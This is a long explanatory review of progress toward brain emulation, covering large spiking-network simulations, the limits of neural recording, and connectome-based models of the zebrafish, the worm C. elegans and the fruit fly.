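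NEST can also run much larger networks than biologists can specify. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that NEST's benchmark networks have reached a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, whereas its models of particular brain regions have millions of neurons. One of these models has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and represents each of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex by a patch of one square millimetre. On 32 graphics processors (GPUs), it took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Golosio and colleagues compared the model's spikes with those from an earlier version of their program, which tests the software but not whether a macaque's neurons behave the same way.

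### A human-sized network at Fudan University

*BrainCog* (2022) describes a human brain model with 860 million spiking neurons, a hundredth of the number in a real brain. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai soon reached the full number. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports a run with 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Lu and colleagues published a journal article on the project in 2024.

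The wiring comes from MRI scans of one person, the paper's corresponding author. The team divided his brain into 23,863 voxels and gave each a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter, about 3.6 million on average. They then estimated how strongly each pair of voxels is connected using diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. Only 0.72 per cent of the pairs had any connection, so about 4 million measured values determine 47.8 trillion synapses, or one value for more than ten million synapses. Diffusion MRI also cannot show which way signals travel along a fibre.

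Even the synapse total is uncertain. The model's neurons receive an average of 1,000 inputs each, or 100 in the cerebellum, for a total of 23.9 trillion connections. That is exactly half the reported number, perhaps because the team counted two types of receptor at each connection. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a real human neuron can have up to 10,000 synapses.

Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. At the lower firing rate, simulating a year of life would take 65 years.

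Lu and colleagues checked the model against functional MRI of the same man. They calculated the blood-flow signal that the simulated spikes would produce in each voxel, compared it with the scan, and adjusted the model's synapse strengths as the scan went on. With the man at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. But the team had tuned the model to those signals, so the correlation measures how closely the model can follow a scan, which is easier than predicting one.

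In a second, harder test, the man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant he found them. The team fitted only the visual area that receives the input, and the model computed the activity everywhere else. The average correlation fell to 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. The model's activity also predicted his ratings over 30 trials with a correlation of 0.575, accounting for about a third of their variation. This result is meaningful, but it depends partly on the man's recorded brain activity, because the team derived the model's visual input from his scans during the task.

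### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. The Fudan model has roughly 9,000 times as many neurons, but those in the mouse simulation are far more realistic. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which co-led the work, reports almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions.

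Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. The program calculates the ion flow and voltage in each compartment, so it can represent a signal that starts on one branch of a dendrite and fades before it reaches the cell body. A point neuron can't represent this because it has no branches. At 300 compartments per neuron, the computer would have to track about 3 billion voltages.

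The neurons' properties came from the Allen Cell Types Database and the wiring from the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The atlas shows only which regions of the mouse brain send fibres to which others, so the team had to infer the individual synapses. One second of simulated activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. Arkhipov said that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

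GeekWire's account describes no comparison with recordings from a mouse. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulation and represents sensory input only crudely. Arkhipov cautioned that a model can run at this scale and still be unfinished or wrong. He presented the work as a test of technical feasibility, and by that standard it went well. He thinks a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

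### The largest run of 2026

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human-sized network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The neurons are again point neurons, and the wiring again comes from MRI.

The main achievement is in communication. Whenever a neuron fires, the program has to notify thousands of others, many of them on distant nodes. The average message was only 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending each message separately would waste most of their capacity. CerebroSim bundles messages that are travelling in the same direction. It also takes advantage of the time real spikes take to travel along an axon. The average delay in this model is about 75 steps, so the program can hold a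 message until a convenient moment or send it early. These two methods made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

CerebroSim also saves memory by not storing each neuron's targets. It draws them at random, within limits set by the MRI data, so it can keep the starting number, or seed, of its random-number generator and produce the same list again each time the neuron fires. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. An emulation would have to store every synapse, because a measured connectome cannot be regenerated from a seed.

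Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan model does not store information on individual synapses. Its GPUs had too little memory to do so. They had 224 terabytes in total, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes more than 4.5 bytes, which would leave almost no room for the synapse's strength.

Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing for the main part of a run, but not how many seconds of brain activity it simulated, so readers can't compare its speed with real time. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version and describe how the patterns differ, but don't compare either with recordings from people. They also mention an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals, which they attribute partly to incomplete models of how neurons affect blood flow.

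Golosio and colleagues estimated that the German supercomputer JUPITER could simulate a randomly wired network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Futurism wrongly reported that the team had already demonstrated this on the machine. Their largest actual simulations, also randomly wired, used 1,024 GPUs of another computer, with 225,000 neurons on each, or about 230 million in total. For larger networks, the team had four GPUs each build only the share they would hold of the full network, and measured the time and memory this took without simulating any activity.

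### Why neuron count is a poor measure

The largest number of neurons simulated reached the human total by 2023 and has not risen since, so judging progress by neuron count alone would mean concluding that the work was finished.

Lu and colleagues at Fudan fitted their model to the brain scans using a version with 200 million neurons, and found that networks of any larger size gave highly consistent signals. They present this as an advantage because it saves computing time. But it also means that comparison with functional MRI cannot distinguish the full model from one with 430 times fewer neurons. Simulating the other 85.8 billion neurons took more computation without making the model any better tested.

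Neuron count also depends heavily on the cells that take the least computing power to simulate. About 80 per cent of the neurons in the Fudan model are in the cerebellum, where each has a tenth as many inputs as a neuron in the cortex. Leaving out the cerebellum would remove four-fifths of the neurons but less than a third of the connections.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore rate brain models from 0 to 3 on what they say are ten dimensions, although their criteria list eleven. Four concern what a model does, such as how complex its behaviour is and how long it can keep learning. The other seven concern its biology, and only one of these is the share of the animal's neurons it includes. A model needs a 3 on all seven to qualify as a "minimal brain emulation". No existing model scores highly on every dimension, and some of the properties are missing from all of them.

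The next table gives scores for the three large simulations on the seven biological criteria. The scores are estimates based on the published descriptions, not Zanichelli and colleagues' own.

| Dimension | Requirement for a 3 | Fudan | Fugaku | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, verified connectome | 1–2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Share of neurons | About the whole body | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | 2 | 2 | 2 |
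| Plasticity | Connections that grow and disappear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron model | Several compartments | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | Interacting systems with feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | 2 | 2 or more | 2 |

CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Fudan model but doesn't improve on any of its scores. The simulation with by far the fewest neurons has the only 3 in the table.

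Smaller models can also be easier to check. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues built a model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex and adjusted its connections until the firing matched recordings from living mice. They could do this because laboratories can record from individual cells in that part of the brain. No such data exist for most of the neurons in a human-sized model.

### How fast recording has improved

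In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected published recordings going back to the 1950s. They found that the number of neurons recorded at the same time had doubled about every 7.4 years, much more slowly than computing power.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a newer chart, adapted from one that Urai and colleagues published in 2022, which measures data rate instead of neurons. They define it as

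data rate = neurons recorded at once × samples per second

and count no more than 200 samples a second, so that electrodes do not get credit for sampling far faster than neurons fire. A microscope that photographs a million neurons twice a second and a set of electrodes that follows 10,000 neurons at full speed both score 2 million.

By this measure, recording has improved about a hundredfold in the 17 years since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. At Stevenson and Kording's rate, it would have improved only fivefold, though the comparison is loose because the two measures differ. The Allen Institute, whose investigator Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, puts the time for a hundredfold gain in the number of neurons at 25 years, or a doubling every 3.8 years.

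The rate varies greatly with the method. Since 2008, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once has grown from a few hundred to several thousand, doubling roughly every five years. Calcium imaging has gone from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex, doubling about every two years. Voltage imaging, which uses a sensor that responds to a neuron's voltage and can show single spikes, has gone from hundreds to tens of thousands. Much of the acceleration therefore came from optical methods, as Kurzweil would expect when a new technology overtakes an old one. But calcium imaging, which records the most neurons, is too slow to detect most of their spikes.

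Coverage depends mainly on the size and transparency of the animal. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Animal | Share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | about 80% |
| Worm | about 50% |
| Mouse | 1–2% |
| Fruit fly | about 1% |
| Human | close to 0% |

The mouse figure is about a million neurons out of 70 million. The fly figure may be too low, because Zanichelli and colleagues also mention recordings of tens of thousands of fly neurons, which would be at least 7 per cent of the brain.

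Even the best of these recordings are brief, and most are slow. In one of the largest worm datasets, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in each of about 60 animals for 16 minutes, at 1.7 frames a second. A worm lives for about two weeks, so 16 minutes is less than a thousandth of its life. In larger animals, researchers usually have to hold the head still for the equipment to work, which rules out most natural behaviour.

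If progress continued at the recent rate, the gap for the mouse would close within a few decades. Recording all 70 million neurons at 200 samples a second would produce 14 billion samples a second, 7,000 times the rate of the microscope in the example above. Reaching that rate would take about 13 doublings, or 33 years if each doubling takes 2.6 years and 95 years if each takes 7.4. Schons is closer to the slower estimate, since he thinks the physics may put robust recording of a whole mouse brain out of reach until late this century, if it is ever possible.

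### The physical limits in a living mammal

The scattering of light, one of the obstacles Humphries describes, gets rapidly worse with depth. The share of light that travels a distance d without scattering is

e^(−d/L)

where L is the average distance light travels before it scatters. A realistic value for the infrared light used in deep imaging is 0.2 millimetres. About 0.7 per cent of the light then gets through one millimetre of tissue unscattered, but only two parts in a billion get through four millimetres. A stronger laser can make up for some of the loss, but only until it overheats the neurons. A mouse's cortex is about a millimetre thick, which is why the million-neuron recordings come from there, and the regions underneath are several millimetres down. In a human brain, they are several centimetres down.

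The larval zebrafish avoids most of this difficulty. It is transparent, and its whole brain is less than a millimetre long.

Electrodes can reach any depth but have to push tissue aside. Current high-density probes measure about 70 by 24 micrometres in cross-section. A grid of them spaced 200 micrometres apart throughout a mouse's brain would displace about 4 per cent of it and cut axons and blood vessels. Each probe would also have some 6,000 neurons around every millimetre of its length, far more than it could tell apart.

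With a microscope that scans tissue point by point, recording twice as many neurons also means scanning each one half as often or for half as long. Scanning several points at once helps, but it adds light and therefore heat.

Zanichelli and colleagues say the challenge for the next decade is to record 100 million neurons, more than a mouse has, and warn that physical limits may eventually cap the number. They expect recording whole mammalian brains at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Connectomics has no equivalent limit because it works on dead tissue. If this is right, researchers will one day have a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain but recordings from only a small part of it.

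New funding may pay for more data, but it does not remove the problem. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes that the plan's usefulness and feasibility are in question. Scientists record single neurons in people only from patients in clinical settings, and only in tiny volumes of tissue. Whole-brain data will therefore have to come from coarser methods such as functional MRI, which could not distinguish between the large and small versions of the Fudan model.

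To work around the shortage of recordings, Zanichelli and colleagues propose that researchers learn to predict activity from wiring in small animals, where they can obtain both. They could then apply what they learned to larger brains in which they know only the wiring. This assumes that the rules relating wiring to activity in a fish or a fly also hold in a mammal, which nobody has tested.

### The zebrafish and ZAPBench

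The larval zebrafish is the most promising place to start, because it is a vertebrate and researchers can record most of its brain. Its neurons fire spikes much as human neurons do, and within weeks of hatching it hunts, escapes threats and learns from experience.

Existing models cover only parts of this behaviour. SimZFish, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, combines a simple neural network with a virtual visual system and a simulated body. It reproduces the optomotor response, in which a fish swims along with a moving scene, and the team also built a swimming robot version. Other researchers have used partial wiring diagrams to predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes in position. Each approach models one well-studied function, so neither shows how well a whole-brain model would work.

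Lueckmann and colleagues introduced the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) in 2025 to test predictions of neural activity across the brain. They recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to a series of visual scenes. A model receives a stretch of the recording and forecasts what each neuron will do next. The benchmark compares these forecasts with the part of the recording that the model has not seen.

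Calcium signals change slowly, so a program that predicts that every neuron will stay at its average level can look fairly accurate without having learned anything about the brain. Models therefore need to be compared with such naive forecasts. Lueckmann and colleagues tested two kinds. Time-series models use each neuron's past activity, while video models use the three-dimensional images and can take the neurons' positions into account. Both kinds beat the naive forecasts but left clear room for improvement.

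These results provide little evidence yet about the value of a connectome, since none of the models had one. Researchers are now mapping the same fish's brain synapse by synapse, and Schons expects the combined dataset to be among the most promising for brain modelling. Once the map is finished, researchers could train one model with the real wiring and another with the same number of connections shuffled at random. Better forecasts from the real wiring would be direct evidence that a map of a vertebrate's brain contains usable information about its activity. If the two models did equally well, either the wiring matters less than expected or the recording is too slow to show its effect.

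A good score would still not make a model an emulation. When two neurons are active together, one may be driving the other, or both may be receiving the same input, and a model can predict their activity well without distinguishing between the two cases. Only perturbation experiments could show whether the model represents the real causes.

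## Forty years of modelling the worm from its wiring diagram

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation from it. Researchers did not measure how strongly the neurons in most of the worm's head affect one another until 2023. A model that combines the wiring with the new measurements predicts the worm's responses well, so missing data probably held the field back more than growing complexity did.

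Sceptics often use the worm to argue against brain emulation in general. As Schons puts their case, if a map of 302 neurons has not produced a convincing digital worm in all this time, there is little hope for anything bigger. The worm has stayed the same size while computers and microscopes have improved enormously, so the failure to model it could also support Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. It does so only if modellers failed because the worm turned out to need ever more detail. They may instead have lacked data they knew from the start they would need.

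### What the early models lacked

The 1986 map records about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Like any connectome, it does not give the connections' strength or timing. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2013 warning by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that a wiring diagram alone would not reveal the dynamics of even two neurons.

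Modellers had to estimate the values that nobody had measured. The Virtual C. elegans project of 2005 used machine learning to do this in its simulation of the worm's motor control. OpenWorm, an international open-science collaboration, began a more ambitious model in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular design that lets contributors add new data or test a hypothesis without rebuilding the whole simulation.

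By 2018 the project had joined two main components, which Sarma and colleagues describe in a later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*. One, c302, simulates the network of neurons, and the other, Sibernetic, simulates the worm's body in a fluid or gel. Together they could produce basic crawling. However, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm's movements had no effect on its neurons. It could not follow a smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. Electrical recordings existed for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane), and the team inferred values for many of the others from related channels in other species.

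Most of the field faced the same shortage of data. According to *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* (2022), worm models typically gave every neuron identical properties because biophysical data were missing for most neurons, although real worm neurons behave in many different ways. Haspel and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to recover the missing values by watching the worm move, because too many combinations of values would fit the observed movement.

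### BAAIWorm

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which adds the feedback that OpenWorm lacked. Its virtual worm senses an attractive chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. The worm zigzags towards the source much as a real worm does. The simulation of its body runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

The network contains 136 neurons, or 45 per cent of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues require twice that share for a "whole brain" model. Each neuron consists of many compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel among them. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the rest according to their function.

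An optimisation program then adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium imaging. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This error measures fit rather than prediction, because the program had tuned the network to reproduce such correlations. The connections also did not have to match the known neurotransmitters strictly, so some model synapses may excite where the real ones inhibit.

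BAAIWorm leaves out the other 166 neurons and every behaviour except this one form of navigation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore classes it as a model of a specific behaviour, not a complete digital copy of the nervous system. Like all the other worm simulations Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, it also omits neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them.

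### Activating neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured directly how the worm's neurons affect one another. The team used worms genetically modified to carry a protein that activates neurons under purple light, a calcium sensor, and a set of fluorescent colours that identifies each cell. A laser spot the size of one neuron activated a single cell for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a microscope recorded the others. The team activated another neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm.

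The measurements, pooled from 113 worms, covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all the pairs in the head, counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent of those measured, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. About 11 per cent of these effects were inhibitory. For many of the remaining pairs, the evidence was too weak to show whether the second neuron responded, so they may still be connected.

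The wiring diagram only partly predicted the results. A direct synapse between two neurons made a response more likely, and the likelihood fell as the number of synapses on the shortest route between them increased. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs with no direct connection responded strongly.

Since a signal can travel by several routes at once, the team also compared the measurements with a simulation of the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, and used common assumptions about timing. To score the predictions, they used

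R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it predicted the size of each response less accurately than the average would have, though it did identify pairs that tended to respond more strongly. When the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without allowing any new connections, the score improved but remained poor.

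The team immobilised the worms for the recordings. When free to move, these worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses varied from trial to trial and from worm to worm, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition.

### Signals outside the synapses

To find out whether signals were bypassing the wiring, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. The mutation disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other chemicals that spread beyond synapses. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring diagram better than those of normal worms, although the match was still poor.

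The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

Across the whole dataset, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms and demonstrably not connected in the mutants. These pairs, which make up 4 per cent of the functional connections, may communicate entirely outside synapses. The true share is probably higher, since the test misses weak signals and pairs that also communicate through synapses. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as the others, so neuropeptides can do more than slowly adjust how excitable a neuron is.

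*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez et al., 2023) maps where neuropeptide signals could travel. The map combines data on each neuron's anatomy and gene expression with biochemical tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors. If one neuron makes a neuropeptide and another has a receptor for it, the map can include a link between them. The resulting network is dense, and biologists have hardly studied several of its most highly connected neurons.

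The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) reports that the average neuron has more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones, so adding the map to the wiring diagram more than doubles the number of links. But the added links are only possible ones, inferred from molecules, and nobody has shown that most of them carry a signal in a living worm. The far smaller set of 53 pairs is much firmer evidence.

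*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had already mapped some of the same neuropeptide links, together with those of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, and described the importance of signalling outside synapses as well established. Modellers who left this signalling out mostly did so because they lacked data on it. More recent work found that it can act within a second, which makes it harder to dismiss as slow background regulation.

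### A model that uses only the wiring

A year after the atlas, a preprint from the same laboratory gave the wiring diagram much more credit. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a simple model in which the activity of all the neurons at one moment determines their activity at the next:

x(t + 1) = A × x(t) + stimulus + noise

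Here x lists the activity of every neuron, and A is a table of each neuron's influence on every other. The team fixed an entry in A at zero wherever the worm has no synapse. They fitted the other entries to recordings from the activation experiments, rather than basing them on synapse counts.

They tested the model on worms that had not been used to fit it, by activating neurons in the simulation and comparing the responses with those of the real worms. Its predictions reached 92 per cent of the limit set by how reproducible the worms' responses were. If responses in one group of worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in another, for example, no model could be expected to do much better than 0.5, and a score of 92 per cent would correspond to 0.46. The figure therefore does not mean that the model explains 92 per cent of the worm's brain activity.

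The model also predicted responses in neurons with no direct connection to the activated one. After two time steps, the effect of a stimulus depends on A × A, which includes every route through one intermediate neuron, and later steps include longer routes. Performance fell sharply when the team shuffled the wiring but kept the same number of connections. Adding connections that the worm does not have did not improve performance.

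These results suggest that the earlier simulation failed mainly because synapse counts are a poor measure of strength, not because most signals travel outside the wiring. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be a minority of communication overall but still be very important for particular connections. He added that differences between worms could hide some of this signalling.

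The fitted strengths might also be compensating for neuropeptides. Most worm neurons are only a few synapses apart, so a model without neuropeptides could reproduce the effect of a signal from RID by strengthening an indirect route through other cells. Researchers could check this by fitting the model to normal worms and using it to predict the responses of the *unc-31* mutants. If it predicted responses that the mutants do not have, the fitted synapses would be compensating for neuropeptides.

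### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models each cover part of the path from wiring to behaviour. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the neurons that control forward and backward crawling, activates them one at a time, and compares the resulting map with the one that Randi and colleagues measured. The simulated network settled into a state that favoured forward movement.

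*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) starts from recorded neural activity rather than the wiring diagram. It infers which behaviour the worm is engaged in and generates the changing shape of its body. This is useful for building an embodied model, but it does not explain how the wiring produced the activity.

Other work gives the complexity brake more support. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) points out that a worm can learn within a minute. A map of average responses, like the 2023 atlas, therefore cannot show how one neuron's influence on another changes as the worm learns. Leifer's group also found that the clusters of neurons wired together mostly differ from the clusters that respond together. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*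 still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### Too little data or too much complexity

Haspel and colleagues explain OpenWorm's difficulties by saying that "data was the limiting factor all along." The dates support this. Biologists first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and the colour code that identifies each neuron in a recording appeared only in 2021. Even then, the usual light-sensitive proteins and calcium sensors worked badly together across a whole nervous system. *TWISP* (2024) reports this problem and describes the strain of worm that Leifer's group developed to solve it. The first large set of activation data appeared in 2023, so modellers have had such data for only three of the past forty years.

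They have also had little organised support. Many laboratories study the worm, but usually with grants for narrow questions, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that none has all the expertise a full simulation needs. In 2021, Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for a dedicated institute modelled on the Allen Institute, but none existed when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Schons calls the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm limited and often inaccurate, but remarkable for the money available. But money would not have been enough before the recordings became possible, as the Human Brain Project found with much larger brains.

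The missing experiments look feasible. Haspel and colleagues estimate that a full model would require about 900,000 seconds of recording (250 hours, not the 250 days they state), for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated instrument could process about 50,000 worms a year, so two could finish within a year. Randi and colleagues recorded for at most 75 hours and activated neurons about 9,000 times, a tenth of the number proposed. The 900,000-second estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how complicated each neuron's response is, and it comes from scientists who want to run the project.

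Most of the evidence of growing complexity concerns what biologists know about the worm, not what a model needs. They have identified 461 pairings of neuropeptides and receptors. They have also found that up to half of the synaptic connections may differ between two worms of the same age, which undermines the assumption that one diagram describes all worms. Ignoring neuropeptides can make a model's predictions worse for particular neurons, such as RID. But adding links outside the wiring diagram did not improve Creamer and colleagues' model across the head as a whole.

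That result is limited evidence against the complexity brake, because it applies only to immobilised worms, single stimuli and responses over a few seconds. A hungry worm crawling towards food may depend much more on the signals the model leaves out.

### Observations that would decide between them

More recordings could help separate the explanations. If lack of data is the main obstacle, the errors of a given type of model should keep falling as recordings accumulate, until they are as small as the natural variation between worms. If models need ever more biological detail, errors should level off before that point, fall when modellers add a new mechanism, and then level off again.

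The first results support the data explanation. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks that could predict the activity of 284 worms up to about 20 seconds ahead. In their best-scaling model, each doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. They calculated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take roughly 30 times as much data, or 8,400 worms. That is almost five doublings, which would cut the error to about a ninth if the trend held, but nobody knows whether it would hold that far. The networks also predict activity without using the wiring or reproducing what causes the activity.

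Measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same worm would be a stronger test. Existing data on them come from different animals, so researchers cannot tell whether two worms respond differently because their synapses differ. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes recording and stimulating a worm's neurons, then mapping its synapses and molecules with expansion microscopy. If the wiring explained most of the differences between individuals, the problem would have been missing measurements. If worms with similar wiring and molecules still responded differently, modellers would have to look for other causes, such as hunger or recent experience.

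Boyden and Körding also suggest removing an ion channel from the model and comparing the result with a worm that lacks the gene for that channel. A model that has only learned to imitate normal activity would probably fail this test, because its training data would not include the altered worm.

A broader test is whether one model can produce many behaviours. Haspel and colleagues want a single simulation to reproduce crawling, turning, feeding, egg-laying, defecation and mating. If modellers could add each behaviour by collecting more of the same data, the complexity brake would be weak in the worm, where it should be easiest to overcome, but needing a new class of signal or a more detailed neuron each time would support it. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning because it takes longer than the recordings they propose, so it would need separate experiments.

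## What models built on the fly's wiring diagram can predict

A simple model of the fruit fly's brain, built almost entirely from its wiring diagram, agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. This is the strongest evidence so far that an emulation could leave out most biological detail. However, the experiments mainly tested which neurons take part in a reflex, a much easier question than what the whole brain is doing. More spectacular demonstrations followed in 2026, including a virtual fly publicised as a brain "upload". Engineers had designed or trained the links between brain and body, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence about the wiring.

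### A whole brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain. They built the model in four steps:

1. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron. It rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. The team took these values, and those for timing, from earlier models and electrical recordings.
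2. The strength of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses.
3. Its sign depends on the neurotransmitter that software predicts for the sending neuron. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit, and all others excite.
4. A single number, W, converts synapses into voltage. The weight of a connection is the number of synapses × W, with a plus or minus sign.

W is the model's only free parameter. The team set it at 0.275 millivolts so that a motor neuron in the feeding circuit reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. At this value, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, because the spike's effect fades within milliseconds and the voltage responds slowly. A steady input of 100 spikes a second would need only about 50 synapses.

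Nothing in the model fires until the experimenter activates some neurons. An inhibitory neuron therefore has no effect unless something else has already excited its targets.

### Predictions about feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, so researchers can tell from the movement whether MN9 is active. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in one of 100 runs.

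Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. The model was less accurate about which cells the reflex depends on. Silencing five of the ten types disrupts feeding in real flies, but in the model, silencing only three of these reduced MN9's firing by more than the team's chosen threshold of 20 per cent.

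For a broader test, the team used light to activate 106 cell types in live flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87 per cent of the time, because most types have no effect. Its results for positive cases are more informative, since ten of its eleven positive predictions were correct and it correctly identified ten of the fourteen types that trigger the movement.

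The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress MN9, though not enough to block the response to a strong sugar signal. Biologists had not expected this, because they thought these neurons attracted flies to mildly salty food. Experiments on live flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. Activating the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water, but did not stop them from responding to a solution 20 times as concentrated. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from responding to either solution, as the model had also predicted.

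For water, the team silenced six cell types that the model predicted were necessary for the reflex, and five of them were. The model was also right about four of the five other types it predicted were unnecessary.

### Grooming, and the overall score

The team had used the feeding circuit to set W, so grooming is a more independent test. When dust touches a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons activate a small circuit, and the fly brushes the antennae with its front legs. The team activated 147 of these sensory neurons in the model and looked for the cells that drove one of the circuit's known output neurons. They found members of each cell type that earlier experiments had identified.

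Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one cell in this circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and calcium imaging in live flies confirmed this. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, but the second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the cell. Silencing those three neurons in the model removed the difference between the groups, but the team had not yet tried this in a fly.

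Of the 164 predictions the researchers could compare with experiments, 91 per cent agreed. Without the light-activation screen, where negative results were common, the figure was 84 per cent. If the screen contributed 106 of the predictions, about 49 of the other 58 were correct.

These results mostly concern whether a neuron fires or whether silencing it matters. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. A model can therefore do well on such tests without reproducing the timing or amount of activity, and an emulation would need both.

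### Where the simple model failed

Some of the model's failures had identifiable causes. In real flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers proboscis extension, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory neuron, freeing cells further along the pathway from that neuron's inhibition. In the model, that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect on those cells.

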